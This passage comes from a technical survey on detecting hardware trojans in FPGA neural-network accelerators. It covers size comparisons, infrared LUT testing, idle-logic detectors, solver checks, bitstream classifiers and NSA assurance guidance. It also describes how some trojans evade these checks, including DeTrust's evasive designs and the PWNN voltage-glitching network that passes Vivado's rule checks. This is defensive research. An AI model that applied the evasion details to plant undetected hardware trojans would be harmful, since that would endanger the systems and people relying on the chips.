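Published trojans add little to an accelerator's size, from 0.24% for the DPU trojan to 6.71% for the largest version of the FINN-Tro counter. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much the size of a clean design varies between builds. Ahmed and colleagues built one clean accelerator per network, so their figures don't show that variation.

In *FLATS*, a study of tamper detection, Duncan, Skipper and colleagues synthesised four small public test circuits twice with the same version of Vivado. The second time, they made Vivado leave one input and one output of each LUT free, which doesn't change what a circuit computes.

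| Design | What changed | LUTs before | LUTs after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINN digit network | Trojan added (largest case) | 13,743 | 14,665 | +6.71% |
| FINN CIFAR-10 network | Trojan added (largest case) | About 25,500 | About 26,100 | +2.50% |
| c432 | One synthesis constraint | 60 | 51 | −15.0% |
| c499 | One synthesis constraint | 59 | 63 | +6.8% |
| c880 | One synthesis constraint | 68 | 76 | +11.8% |
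| c7552 | One synthesis constraint | 270 | 301 | +11.5% |

The constraint changed every circuit's size by more than the largest FINN-Tro trojan did. These circuits are tiny, and few engineers would reserve part of every LUT, so ordinary changes of settings would probably change a large accelerator's size by less. Even so, a size difference of a few percent between builds with different settings is weak evidence of a trojan, and a difference of 0.24% is no evidence.

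The comparison is much more precise if both designs are built with the same tool version and settings. A deployer can also measure normal variation by building a clean version several times with different settings. If the results all fall within 1% of each other, an increase of 6.71% needs an explanation. Buyers in positions C and D have no clean version to build.

Totals can also mislead. The trojaned digit accelerators used up to 6.90% more block RAM than the clean one, but that is only one extra block, since the clean one uses 14.5 of the chip's 140 blocks (Vivado counts half-blocks). On the CIFAR-10 network, one extra block is an increase of about 1%. A deployer learns more by listing the blocks and matching each one to a layer's weights or a buffer.

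The same list can reveal types of element that an accelerator should not need. One is the internal configuration port, which lets a running circuit rewrite parts of the chip's configuration. In an experiment by Duncan and colleagues, a malicious core with access to this port passed a standard check that compares the configuration read back from the chip with a reference. Few neural network accelerators need the port, so a buyer who finds it in a core should ask why it is there.

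Logic that connects to nothing also deserves an explanation if it survives synthesis, which normally deletes it. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that synthesis removes some trojans with unconnected outputs. If a finished design contains an oscillator that connects to nothing, either the source code included an instruction to keep it or somebody added it after synthesis. Unconnected wires are weaker evidence of a trojan. In one encryption core that the researchers examined, two modules each had 18 signals that led nowhere, and none had anything to do with the trojan.

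Counting LUTs will not reveal a change to the contents of an existing one. Duncan and colleagues altered a single LUT in a circuit that compares cryptographic hashes, which made the circuit report a match for every input. The design still used the same number of LUTs.

### Filling the spare space

The digit accelerator leaves about three quarters of its chip's LUTs empty, and the CIFAR-10 accelerator leaves about half. Someone who edits the bitstream could put a trojan in the empty LUTs. One defence is to fill them with logic that the deployer can check later. Engineers first proposed this for custom chips and later adapted it to FPGAs. According to Duncan and colleagues, the FPGA versions concentrate on filling the space and lack a thorough way to test the filler.

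FLATS uses an infrared camera to test prepared LUTs, both those in the design and those added as filler. Each has a spare output connected back to a spare input. When a control circuit enables this loop, the LUT switches about 300 million times a second and warms up slightly. The loop draws only about 15 microwatts, so heat from the rest of the chip would hide the warming. The control circuit therefore turns the loop on and off once a second, and software searches up to 100 seconds of video for the pixel whose brightness rises and falls at the same rate.

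A few loops near the edges of the design are reference points. The deployer measures the distance from each one to the LUT under test and compares it with a value recorded from a trusted build or calculated from the layout. The control circuit can also run a loop only when the LUT's ordinary inputs have particular values, so changing those inputs should stop the loop.

On an AMD Kintex-7 chip, 25 repeated measurements located each LUT to within about one pixel, although the error ranges of neighbouring LUTs overlapped slightly. When the researchers moved one LUT to a different part of the chip, its distance from the reference points changed by up to 29%. They argue that the method would also detect a change to a single LUT's contents, but they report measurements for only one attack, the moved LUT.

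Preparing the LUTs made the four test circuits at most 11.8% larger, apparently not counting the control circuit. The camera also needs a view of the silicon, which many chips provide because their packages leave the back exposed. Checking time is a bigger problem for an accelerator. At one minute per LUT, the digit network's 13,743 LUTs would take nine and a half days, and all 53,200 on the chip would take 37. Duncan and colleagues note that the chance of detection is proportional to the share of LUTs checked. A deployer could check a sample, but a small one could easily miss a trojan of 62 LUTs.

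FLATS detects changes made after the deployer has prepared the LUTs, such as an edited bitstream. A trojan that a supplier or a compromised compiler had added earlier would be part of FLATS's reference.

### Logic that tests never exercise

Other researchers look for logic that stays idle, rather than at the size of the design, since a trojan has to stay idle to go unnoticed during testing. The three best-known methods are unused circuit identification (UCI), VeriTrust and FANCI. All three need source code or a netlist, but not a golden design.

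*DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) gives a small example of how they differ. A clean circuit outputs 1 when its inputs d1 and d2 are both 1. The trojaned version does the same unless two trigger signals, t1 and t2, are both 1, in which case it outputs d2 regardless of d1. Suppose the tests never set t1 and t2 to 1 together.

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced **UCI**, which records pairs of signals during the tests, where one signal depends on the other. If the two are equal throughout, the logic between them had no effect, so UCI reports it. In the example, "d1 AND d2" equals the final output throughout the tests, so UCI reports the logic between them, which is the trojan.

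**VeriTrust**, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013), checks whether a circuit still needs all its inputs if its output can take any value in the truth-table rows that the tests never reach. The example has four inputs and therefore 16 rows, and the tests never reach the four in which t1 and t2 are both 1. If those four rows are filled in to match "d1 AND d2", the output no longer depends on t1 or t2, so VeriTrust reports them as possible trigger inputs.

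**FANCI** analyzes logic without running tests. For each input of a piece of logic, it computes a control value, which is the share of truth-table rows in which flipping that input changes the output. The control values are 0.125 for t1 (2 of 16 rows), 0.125 for t2, 0.375 for d1 and 0.625 for d2, so the average is 0.3125. FANCI reports the output as suspicious if the average, or a similar summary, falls below a threshold that the user sets. A trigger that compares dozens of bits has control values close to zero. Its truth table would be too large to compute in full, so FANCI estimates the values from a sample of rows.

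*DeTrust* compares the methods by what they miss and how often they raise false alarms.

| Method | Needs test runs | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | Yes | Known trojans that evade it | Some, even after thorough tests |
| VeriTrust | Yes | Unknown in 2014, before *DeTrust* | Some, even after thorough tests |
| FANCI | No | Possible if the threshold is low | Many if the threshold is high |

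For UCI and VeriTrust, the number of false alarms depends on the tests. With no tests they would report every wire, and each useful test shortens the list. FANCI's results don't depend on the tests, which helps a deployer who doesn't trust the test writers.

#### Results

Hicks and colleagues tried UCI on a SPARC processor running on an FPGA, and UCI stopped all three of their attacks. They expected false alarms, so their system replaces the suspicious logic with a detector. If the processor later needs the missing logic, the detector interrupts the processor and software does the work instead. An accelerator doesn't execute a program in this way, but a deployer could do something similar by running the quantised model on an ordinary processor for the affected image.

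VeriTrust and FANCI both flagged every trojan in the public Trust-Hub collection. A much simpler check, listing the lines of source code that the tests never executed, also caught many of them, which makes the result less impressive.

FANCI faced a harder test in a 2013 contest in which research groups from several continents submitted their own trojaned designs. In *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit Identification*, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) had about three days to analyse all the designs and spent about an hour on each reading FANCI's results. They caught every trojan with a rare trigger, including one that waited for a particular 66-bit pattern. Most of the frequently active trojans got past FANCI, as the researchers had expected, because it looks only for logic that rarely matters. They recommend combining it with ordinary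 testing, which should find trojans that act often.

In the contest, the method's run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lines of code, and some modules would have needed more than the three days available. The results were harder to interpret for heavily pipelined designs, which have registers between almost every step. Accelerators are heavily pipelined, so an hour of reading would probably not be enough for one.

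Then *DeTrust* presented trojans that evade all three methods and still pass functional tests. It also proposes extensions to VeriTrust and FANCI that make evasion harder, but these take much more computation and don't solve the problem. A clean report from any of the three therefore doesn't prove that a design is free of trojans, though a report that lists something suspicious can still lead an engineer to a real one.

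### Checking each row of each LUT

The method in *Design for Assurance* combines idle-logic analysis with a proof, and it works on LUTs, so it suits FPGA designs. It synthesises the purchased core into LUTs with Yosys or Vivado and simulates the netlist with random inputs. A script then lists the signals that never changed and, separately, the LUTs with at least one truth-table row that was never selected. The researchers lengthen the simulation until neither list gets shorter.

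Each remaining entry becomes a statement for a solver to prove, such as "this signal is always 0" or "these two inputs are never both 1". If the statement is false, the solver returns the values that break it, and for a trojan those values are the trigger.

AES-T1000 is a Trust-Hub encryption core that leaks its key when it receives one particular 128-bit input. After 10 clock cycles, 499 signals in its top-level module hadn't changed. After 400 cycles, only the trigger still hadn't changed. The solver needed three steps to trace it back through two registers to that input, which random testing would almost certainly have missed.

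The list of LUT rows helps find trojans that equivalence checking can't detect, such as the one that Hu, Zhang and colleagues hid behind internal conditions that never arise in normal operation. Every signal in the design's top-level module changed normally during simulation, but 128 LUTs, which choose between the correct encrypted output and the secret key, had four rows that no input combination ever reached. The solver proved that these rows are unreachable, so it gave no counterexample, and an engineer had to notice that the LUTs could output the key. An attacker activates this trojan by disturbing the chip, for instance by running it too fast.

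The number of false alarms varied enormously between designs. The worst case was a 1,024-bit RSA core with a similar trojan:

| Reason for the alarm | AMD netlist | Intel netlist |
|---|---|---|
| An input that stayed constant, such as the reset signal | 1,024 LUTs | 2,169 LUTs |
| An input with no defined value | 88 LUTs | 82 LUTs |
| The trojan | 1 LUT | 1 LUT |
| Length of simulation | Over 400,000 ticks | 2,000,000 ticks |

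An engineer can dismiss most of these alarms in groups. The 1,024 alarms in the AMD netlist all came from the reset signal, which the simulation used only at the start, so resetting the circuit again halfway through would probably have cleared them. Alarms about logic for rare but legitimate events take more thought. In another RSA core, the method reported 15 signals that handle arithmetic overflow, which never occurs in normal operation.

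Once an engineer has confirmed a trigger, the method can also disable it by changing the contents of the LUT that produces it. In simulation, the repaired AES-T1000 still encrypted correctly and no longer leaked its key. A deployer who finds a trojan in a purchased core should probably reject the core, but the repair could keep a system running until a replacement arrives.

The researchers don't consider trojans that are always active, and they acknowledge that some triggers made of several signals could escape detection. They report no results for a neural network accelerator, where there could be many false alarms. A simulation that used only MNIST digits would leave the logic for the corner pixels idle because those pixels are always black, but random images would exercise it. A DPU is harder to exercise fully because it supports many kinds of layer and one customer's network uses only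 some of them. The customer couldn't run the method on the encrypted core anyway.

### What a running counter looks like

FINN's counter trojan seems to be a problem for all these methods because its counter advances with every image. Only the logic that compares the count with its target stays idle.

Suppose a trojan counts images with a 32-bit counter and the deployer simulates 1,000 images. The lowest ten bits change, but the other 22 stay at 0, as does the signal that starts the payload. UCI and the LUT-level method would both report something. The 22 idle bits are weak evidence of a trojan, because a legitimate counter that measures running time would look the same after a short test. The payload's start signal is much more suspicious, because it can change the class scores and has never done so. A solver can then find the count that activates it without simulating billions of images.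 Seven of the 27 trojans in *Design for Assurance* fire after a set number of operations, and the paper reports that the method detects them.

FANCI can detect a trojan triggered by a counter without running the counter. Waksman and colleagues give the example of a 40-bit counter whose final value starts the payload. Only one of about a trillion combinations of the 40 bits starts it, so the control values are tiny and FANCI reports both the trigger and the payload.

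Ahmed and colleagues used a short counter that fires on the fifth image. If the tools trim such a counter to three bits, flipping one bit changes the comparison in two of the eight truth-table rows, giving an ordinary control value of 0.25. Simulating five images would also activate every part of the trojan, so methods that look for idle logic would not flag it. A deployer with a golden model would see the wrong class scores, but a buyer without one could miss the trojan using either kind of check.

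Running images on a fast accelerator can take a 32-bit counter through all its values, so the static analysis matters most for wider counters. It would also flag some legitimate counters, because every layer counts its progress through an image and compares the count with an end value. Those comparisons become true in every inference, so the deployer can rule them out by simulating one image.

### A harmful circuit with nothing idle

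All of these methods assume that harmful logic is extra, idle or oddly connected. The accelerator mentioned earlier, which causes errors in a neighbouring encryption circuit, has no such logic. In *PWNN*, Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology trained a one-bit network with one layer of 35 neurons and compiled it with the standard FINN tools. With random inputs it behaves like any other network of its size, but certain chosen inputs make so many of its internal signals change at once that the chip's supply voltage dips and neighbouring circuits produce errors.

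On a PYNQ-Z2 board, one copy of the network caused errors in 19.5% of encryptions, and an attacker would need 2.85 seconds on average to collect enough errors to recover the key. On the larger ZCU104, one copy caused errors in 2.8% of encryptions on average, and eight copies running together caused errors in 99.5%.

Vivado's design-rule checks passed the network without a warning. These checks look for structures such as oscillating loops of logic, which the network doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues report that Amazon has run these checks on customers' designs before allowing the designs onto its cloud FPGAs. The network's LUTs do what a one-bit network's LUTs always do, and the harm comes from the weights and inputs, so a resource count or a search for idle logic would find nothing suspicious either.

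Xu and colleagues predict that other structural and formal checks would either miss such a network or raise too many false alarms to be practical, but they report running only the design-rule checks. Their demonstration also needed one part that FINN didn't generate, a controller that stores two inputs and feeds them to the network alternately. A reviewer could ask what it was for, but input buffers are common in accelerators.

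One suggested defence is to monitor the chip's voltage or signal delays while it runs and check the neighbouring circuit's results for errors. Finding which circuit caused a voltage dip would still take a lot of manual work because the attack is so brief. A deployer who runs someone else's network can avoid much of the risk by keeping encryption keys off that chip.

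## Can a trained classifier spot a trojan in a raw bitstream?

A buyer in position D has little besides the bitstream. A trained classifier can examine it without source code, a trusted reference or the difficult conversion to a netlist. Researchers collect bitstreams of clean and trojaned circuits, label each one, and train a program to recognize which byte patterns go with which label. The buyer then runs a new file through the program and gets an answer in seconds.

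Published scores for trained classifiers are mostly above 90%, but they come from small test circuits. Nobody appears to have published a test on a trojaned neural network accelerator.

### BLADEI

*Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) presents BLADEI, a classifier for the PYNQ-Z1 board. A neural network looks for local patterns in a 4,096-byte segment of the bitstream file, and a program computes 278 statistics over the whole file, including how often each of the 256 byte values occurs and how often one byte differs from the next. A final step combines both outputs and labels the file clean or trojaned.

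The files average 3.86 MB, and the neural network receives a segment containing about 0.1% of each one. Configuration data on these chips comes in 404-byte frames, so the segment covers about ten of roughly 10,000 frames. If the trojan lies elsewhere, only the whole-file statistics can reveal it, and a small trojan hardly changes them. The spiking-network trojan uses 62 LUTs, whose truth tables take up 496 bytes, or 0.013% of an average file, and its wiring takes up some more.

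The researchers rebuilt 23 Trust-Hub designs with varying place-and-route settings to produce 1,383 bitstreams. They trained BLADEI on 80% of the files and tested it on the rest. It caught 127 of 134 trojaned files, a detection rate of 94.8%. Its F1 score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of trojaned files caught and the share of alarms that are correct.

Stahle-Smith and colleagues don't report how many false alarms BLADEI raised, but their other figures allow an estimate. A fifth of 1,383 is about 277 files, of which about 143 must have been clean. Its average accuracy of 91% implies about 25 mistakes. Seven were misses, so the other 18 or so were false alarms, about 13% of the clean files.

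A plain decision tree matched BLADEI's accuracy of 91%, and three other standard methods reached 90%. The neural network therefore seems to add little, and most of the accuracy probably comes from the whole-file statistics.

Checking one file took 16.4 seconds on the board's ARM processor, about 15 of them spent computing statistics. The researchers propose a circuit that would compute them in about 46 milliseconds while the file loads. That would help a cloud operator that reconfigures its chips all day, but a deployer checking one file before installation can wait 16 seconds.

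### Earlier classifiers

BLADEI grew out of a smaller project. *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025) trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 122 files built mainly from an encryption core and a serial port. The classifier missed 2.86% of trojaned files and raised false alarms on 0.8% of clean ones. With so few files, each figure could come from one misclassification.

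In 2024, other researchers tried recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence piece by piece and keep a memory of what came before. They built 800 bitstreams for each of four small ISCAS test circuits, half of which contained a trojan that made up 2% to 5% of the circuit. The better of their two network types averaged 93.5% accuracy. One of the circuits, c432, needs only about 60 LUTs, about as many as the trojan in the spiking-network accelerator.

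A year earlier, *Automating Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Learning* (Dofe, Rajput and Danesh) presented a proof-of-concept detector that learns without examples of trojans. The detector caught every infected bitstream it was tested on, but that result means little without the false-alarm rate, because a program that flags every file also catches every trojan.

### How many alarms would be real?

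Suppose a classifier catches 95% of trojaned files and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones, which is close to BLADEI's estimated performance, and that one file in 1,000 contains a trojan. Out of 100,000 files, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 trojaned files and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those 10,085 alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of files that contain a trojan, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table uses d = 95%, and its last column uses the 0.8% false-alarm rate from the 2025 project.

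| Files that contain a trojan | Real alarms if f = 10% | Real alarms if f = 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.8% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 1.2% |

Nobody knows what share of accelerators contain trojans. No one has reported a trojaned accelerator from the field, so 1 in 1,000 may be far too high an estimate for an ordinary purchase. A deployer with a specific reason for suspicion, such as a break-in at the supplier, might reasonably assume a probability of 1 in 10, and an alarm from the classifier would then justify an investigation.

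If one file in 1,000 is trojaned, a classifier's false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.095% for half its alarms to be real. To show convincingly that a classifier is that good, researchers would need to run it on about 3,000 clean files without a false alarm, and BLADEI's test included about 143 clean files.

An older netlist detector by Hasegawa and others had the same problem. According to *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), it caught 82.6% of the trojan parts in Trust-Hub circuits, but only 5.13% of the parts it flagged belonged to a trojan. It flagged about half of the clean parts. At that rate, a reviewer of the digit-reading accelerator would have to check nearly 7,000 LUTs.

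BLADEI classifies the bitstream as a whole, so an alarm doesn't show where the trojan is. A deployer with the source can then run an exact comparison against a recovered netlist, but it could have done that without the alarm. A buyer in position D can do little except question the supplier.

### Are the training examples real trojans?

A classifier can only learn from its labels, and many Trust-Hub labels are doubtful. In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) examined 83 of Trust-Hub's 106 designs. Krieg expected a useful example to work as specified, do harm that an attacker can trigger, stay hidden during design and testing, and survive synthesis. Only three designs met all four conditions.

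AES-T800 is an encryption core containing a trojan whose trigger should fire after four particular 128-bit inputs arrive in order. The trigger worked when Krieg simulated the source code, but after synthesis it switched on as soon as the reset ended, because the code described latches, a less predictable kind of storage than flip-flops. The trojan also sends its stolen data to an output that the original core doesn't have. If the buyer leaves that output unconnected, synthesis may delete the entire trojan.

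Krieg's standard is strict, and parts of it don't matter for a bitstream. For example, extra source files and inconsistent indentation count against a design but leave no trace in the finished file. Whether a trojan survives synthesis matters much more, and Krieg's results table marks 36 designs as failing that condition, including 22 of the 28 AES designs. If synthesis removes a trojan, the classifier trains on a clean circuit labelled "trojaned". If researchers connect the extra output to keep the trojan, the classifier may learn to recognise the extra wiring, which a competent attacker would avoid.

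How often this happens depends on the build. *Design for Assurance* found the trigger of AES-T1000 intact in a synthesised netlist, although Krieg lists that trojan among those that don't survive. Stahle-Smith and colleagues may have repaired some of their 23 designs when they adapted them to the PYNQ-Z1. They cite Krieg's paper but don't discuss its findings.

### Designs the classifier has never seen

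Trust-Hub often contains several versions of one circuit, each with a different trojan. If some versions are in the training data and others in the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising the circuit. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*. They trained classifiers to label each of the 49,124 gates in 16 netlists built from five host circuits, and varied only which gates they held back for testing.

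| Gates held back for testing | Trojan gates caught, random forest | F1, random forest | Trojan gates caught, XGBoost | F1, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 85.4% | 0.914 | 93.7% | 0.946 |
| One whole netlist | 57.4% | 0.636 | 72.8% | 0.732 |
| Every version of one host circuit | 39.1% | 0.460 | 54.9% | 0.464 |

XGBoost also combines many decision trees. Both methods lost about half their F1 score on an entirely new circuit. Versions of the same circuit are nearly identical. In the four circuit families with more than one version, 46,626 of 46,628 clean gates shared a name with a gate in another version of the same circuit.

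The score fell for all five host circuits when Xiao and colleagues withheld the whole family from training. The classifiers caught at least 92% of trojan gates in one circuit and at most 20% in another. The researchers stress that five circuits are too few to predict how much the score would fall for other designs.

BLADEI could have the same weakness. Its 1,383 files come from 23 designs, about 60 files each, and changing the place-and-route settings produces more files but no new circuits. Stahle-Smith and colleagues report no test on a design left out of training. They do report that the whole-file statistics identify a file's design family, such as cryptography or microcontrollers, almost perfectly. A classifier that recognises designs this well may partly be remembering which ones had trojans, which would not help a buyer, whose accelerator is always a new design.

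### What changes with an accelerator

None of BLADEI's seven design families is a neural network, and an accelerator's bitstream contains features that small test circuits lack, such as weights. The weights take up about 34 kilobytes of the digit accelerator's bitstream. The largest FINN-Tro trojan adds 922 LUTs, whose truth tables take up about 7 kilobytes. Retraining the clean network could therefore change the byte statistics more than adding the trojan would.

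Weights could also interfere with a method that looks for irregular stretches in a file. In *Bitstream-Level Hardware Trojan Detection in FPGAs using Compression and Complexity Analysis*, Supriya, Ganesh Kumar and colleagues (2026) slide a window along the bitstream and measure how well each part compresses, because added logic should disturb the file's regular patterns. They report that this detects dormant trojans in Trust-Hub designs and locates the affected regions. But trained one-bit weights look almost random, so the parts of an accelerator's file that hold them would probably compress badly with or without a trojan.

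The closest thing to a test on accelerators comes from cloud security. In *Meta-Scanner*, Nassar, Krautter and colleagues sorted 475 designs into three levels of risk with 97.9% accuracy, and 38 of their bitstreams included a neural network. They were looking for circuits that draw enough power to crash a shared chip, and they checked their labels by running designs on a board. Four of their five measurements describe how full and how repetitive the bitstream is compared with an empty one. The fifth is Vivado's power estimate, which a buyer in position D doesn't have. A trojan of a few dozen LUTs that adds a milliwatt would barely affect any of the five.

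Learned detectors for power-wasting circuits have also been tested against attackers who adapt. In *Detection of Stealthy Bitstreams in Cloud FPGAs using Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty tested three earlier detectors on the type of chip used in the PYNQ-Z1. The detectors caught 76% to 96% of ordinary malicious circuits but, judging by the reported rates, only 8 to 11 of 23 circuits whose oscillator parts were scattered across the chip. The paper's own method, which relates distant parts of the bitstream, caught 22 of the 23 and raised two false alarms on 46 clean bitstreams. However, it had trained on scattered circuits, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new tactic.

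Stahle-Smith and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to evade the classifier for future work. Their code is public, so other researchers can check it, but an attacker can also test a trojan against the classifier before delivering it.

A first test of BLADEI on accelerators would be easy to run. Ahmed and colleagues built two clean accelerators and twelve trojaned ones for the PYNQ-Z1, the board BLADEI targets, and left the evaluation of possible checks to future work. BLADEI could process all 14 bitstreams in under four minutes. But two clean bitstreams are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. That would take thousands of clean accelerators built from many different networks, with every version of the test networks kept out of the training data.

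## What does official guidance ask for, and can an ordinary buyer carry it out?

Most of the checks so far come from researchers or from firms that sell tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has turned some of them into requirements for defence programmes that use FPGAs, and anyone can download its guides. The guides rely mainly on equivalence checking, repeated builds and human review, and make little use of trained classifiers. For purchased cores at level 2, the NSA calls using trojan detection tools good practice but warns that the results may not be perfect.

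### Three levels of assurance

The NSA sorts systems into three levels by how much harm the United States would suffer if they failed or an enemy took control of them. At level 1, the armed forces would lose some capabilities but keep the essential ones. At level 2, the consequences would be grave, though backup systems could take over. At level 3, the consequences would be extremely grave and might threaten the government's existence. The NSA also assumes a stronger attacker at higher levels.

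| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy way in, such as an internet-connected network or one person without a security clearance | One difficult way in, such as an insider with a clearance, or several easy ones | Several difficult ways in, possibly with several cleared insiders |
| Technology | Tools that are already public | Proven methods, even if nobody sells them | Anything that research suggests is feasible |
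| Effort | Under six person-years | About fifty person-years | A national priority |

Small academic teams used ordinary tools to build most of the accelerator trojans described earlier, so an attacker who copied them would probably fit within level 1.

A component can have a lower level than the system around it. In a level 2 system, for example, a part whose failure would cause only an acceptable loss drops to level 1. But a networked part cannot have a lower level than another part that trusts it, so a vision accelerator that feeds a steering controller needs at least the controller's level.

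The guidance doesn't apply to systems below level 1, which presumably include most commercial accelerators. But the NSA suggests that programmes building such systems consider the level 1 measures, so an ordinary buyer would naturally start with those measures.

### What the guides demand

Four of the ten threats on the NSA's list cover the ways a trojan could get into an accelerator's design. The broadest is a compromised design cycle, in which an insider or a network intruder alters the source code, the tests or the tools. The NSA wants every function in the design to trace back to an approved requirement, and someone other than the author to review the code. Reviewers must also approve every script that produces RTL or a netlist, which, read literally, includes FINN and hls4ml. This rule may be the most likely to expose the FINN counter trojan, because the equivalence checks in the guides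 start from the RTL, which already contains the trojan.

The test plan must record which lines, branches and signals the tests exercised, and engineers must explain in writing any code the tests missed. This works much like a search for idle logic, since engineers have to account for a trojan payload that stayed inactive during the tests.

For purchased cores, the NSA requires readable source and a review. Even at level 1, the programme must perform or oversee that review, and the NSA rejects evaluations that a vendor obtained from a third party. A laboratory that the buyer hires and supervises might satisfy this rule, but a certificate that came with the core would not. A new version of the core needs a new review.

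The other two threats concern design tools such as Vivado. An attacker may replace the deployer's copy with an altered one, or alter the software at the vendor so that every customer receives the trojan. The NSA's guidance covers alteration at the vendor only from level 2 upwards.

| Threat | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tools enter the deployer's systems | Reproducible build and equivalence check | Either one | Equivalence check, or reproducible build with tools from two distributors |
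| Attacker substitutes the design suite | Check the software against the vendor's signed hash; if that fails, either check above | Check the signed hash; if the vendor supplies none, compare two separately bought copies or use either check above | Check the signed hash, and use either check above |
| Vendor's own release contains the alteration | Not covered | Equivalence check from RTL to bitstream | Equivalence check from RTL to bitstream |

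It makes little practical difference that level 1 seems stricter than level 2 in the first row. Elsewhere in the guides for levels 2 and 3, the NSA asks for a reproducible build to protect the finished design and an equivalence proof to catch trojans added during development. A programme that follows any of the three guides in full therefore does both.

The NSA wants programmes to use equivalence checking "to the greatest extent possible" at every level. At level 1, the check compares the RTL with the placed netlist, and the NSA recommends extending it to the bitstream where commercial tools allow. At levels 2 and 3, it covers the final bitstream. The check should also confirm the chip's configuration settings, such as those for tamper protection, test access and key storage, which comparing the logic alone would not cover.

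At level 2, the NSA assumes that one person with a security clearance may be working for the attacker, and at level 3 that several may be. Many measures at both levels therefore use two teams or an independent team. At level 3, for example, the NSA requires several cleared people who did not design the circuit to review every stage from source code to bitstream.

### What a reproducible build catches

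A reproducible build runs the same source through the same tool on two computers and checks that both produce the same bitstream. When a programme uses this method to check its design suite, the NSA wants a third party to repeat the build. The repeat build must use a separately purchased copy of the software, installed by a different administrator. Everything else must match, including the tool version, operating system, RTL, purchased cores, scripts and settings. Both builds must produce an unencrypted, uncompressed bitstream, and the two files may differ only in header information such as timestamps.

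If an attacker has altered the deployer's copy of Vivado to add 62 LUTs to every accelerator, a build from the other copy won't have them, so the bitstreams will differ however rare the trigger. Comparing the bitstreams doesn't require decoding them, so the method works on UltraScale+ chips and on designs full of DSP blocks, where public tools can't recover a complete netlist. It also works for the buyer of an encrypted DPU, who can build the core twice without being able to read it.

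Both sides must also compare hashes of their installed software, which might expose the altered copy before the build. The build adds protection against changes the hashes don't cover, such as an altered program elsewhere on the computer. It can also expose an edited bitstream if the deployer compares the file it is about to load with a fresh build.

A reproducible build misses any trojan that both builds share. If a supplier hid one in a purchased core, both bitstreams contain it. Both would also contain the FINN counter trojan, unless the second build starts from the trained network with a separately obtained copy of FINN.

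The remaining risk comes mostly from the vendor's official release. Suppose each copy of the tool has an independent chance q of having been altered by an attacker, and the official release has a chance s of containing a trojan. With one build, the chance of a trojan from the tool is s + (1 − s)q. With two matching builds, the chance of missing one is at most about s + (1 − s)q². Using invented figures of 1% for q and 0.1% for s, the second build reduces the risk from 1.1% to 0.11%. The vendor's release accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so a third build would barely help.

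### A trojan in every copy

The guides for levels 2 and 3 use almost identical words about altered official releases of the vendor's software. The NSA writes that encryption, signatures and hashes "would have no mitigating value", since the vendor would sign the altered software as genuine. It considers a full inspection of the software too expensive for a single programme. That leaves checking the tool's output, for which the NSA offers only equivalence checking from RTL to bitstream. It does not list reproducible builds for this threat. The NSA also wants all design work done on an isolated network, so that an altered tool can't send the design to an outsider.

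This relies most on a check that can be hard to complete for accelerators. The NSA acknowledges that secret bitstream formats and synthesis optimisations hinder the check, and recommends running the checker after each build step and giving it hints about which elements correspond.

The phrase "to the greatest extent possible" also sets no minimum. In experiments by Cahill and colleagues, checks on clean designs finished within minutes, while some checks on altered designs were still running after a week. A programme that abandons an unfinished check and records that it did what was possible could therefore approve an altered design. A commercial bitstream checker such as PV-Bit may not be enough either, because its maker worked with the chip vendors, and the suspected attacker here is the vendor.

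Level 2 makes sense for this threat in Vivado, since an attacker would need access inside AMD. It fits an open-source compiler less well. If a project accepts outside contributions and reviews them lightly, one person without special access might get a change into the official release, and that attacker belongs at level 1.

### Would a second tool chain close the gap?

A deployer who distrusts every copy of Vivado could compile the design with an unrelated tool such as Yosys. But different compilers use different LUTs, positions and wires, so the two bitstreams would differ even if neither tool was compromised, and a byte comparison would raise a false alarm every time.

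Programmers can get around this for ordinary software compilers. They compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with and its builds are repeatable, the final program should match the original compiler bit for bit. The method needs the compiler's source code, which AMD doesn't publish for Vivado.

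Replacing Vivado entirely would require open-source programs for every step up to the bitstream, which is impractical for most accelerators because public knowledge of AMD's bitstream formats is incomplete. Yosys also couldn't read an encrypted DPU.

A more practical plan is to synthesise the design with Yosys, use Vivado only for placement, routing and bitstream generation, and compare the finished bitstream with the Yosys netlist. Cahill and colleagues did this with Lattice's tools, and their designs grew by about 15%. With the same increase, both FINN accelerators would still fit. The digit network would need about 15,800 LUTs, or 30% of its chip instead of 26%, and the CIFAR-10 network about 29,300, or 55% instead of 48%.

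The comparison is harder. The designs that Cahill and colleagues checked this way were all less than a third the size of the digit network. McKendrick and colleagues matched a larger design, but their reference netlist came from Vivado. Combining the two approaches looks feasible for a small FINN accelerator if the public tools decode its block RAM correctly.

AMD's Vitis HLS generates most of a FINN accelerator's RTL, so a deployer who suspects AMD also has to check the RTL against the C++ first.

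### What it costs an organisation

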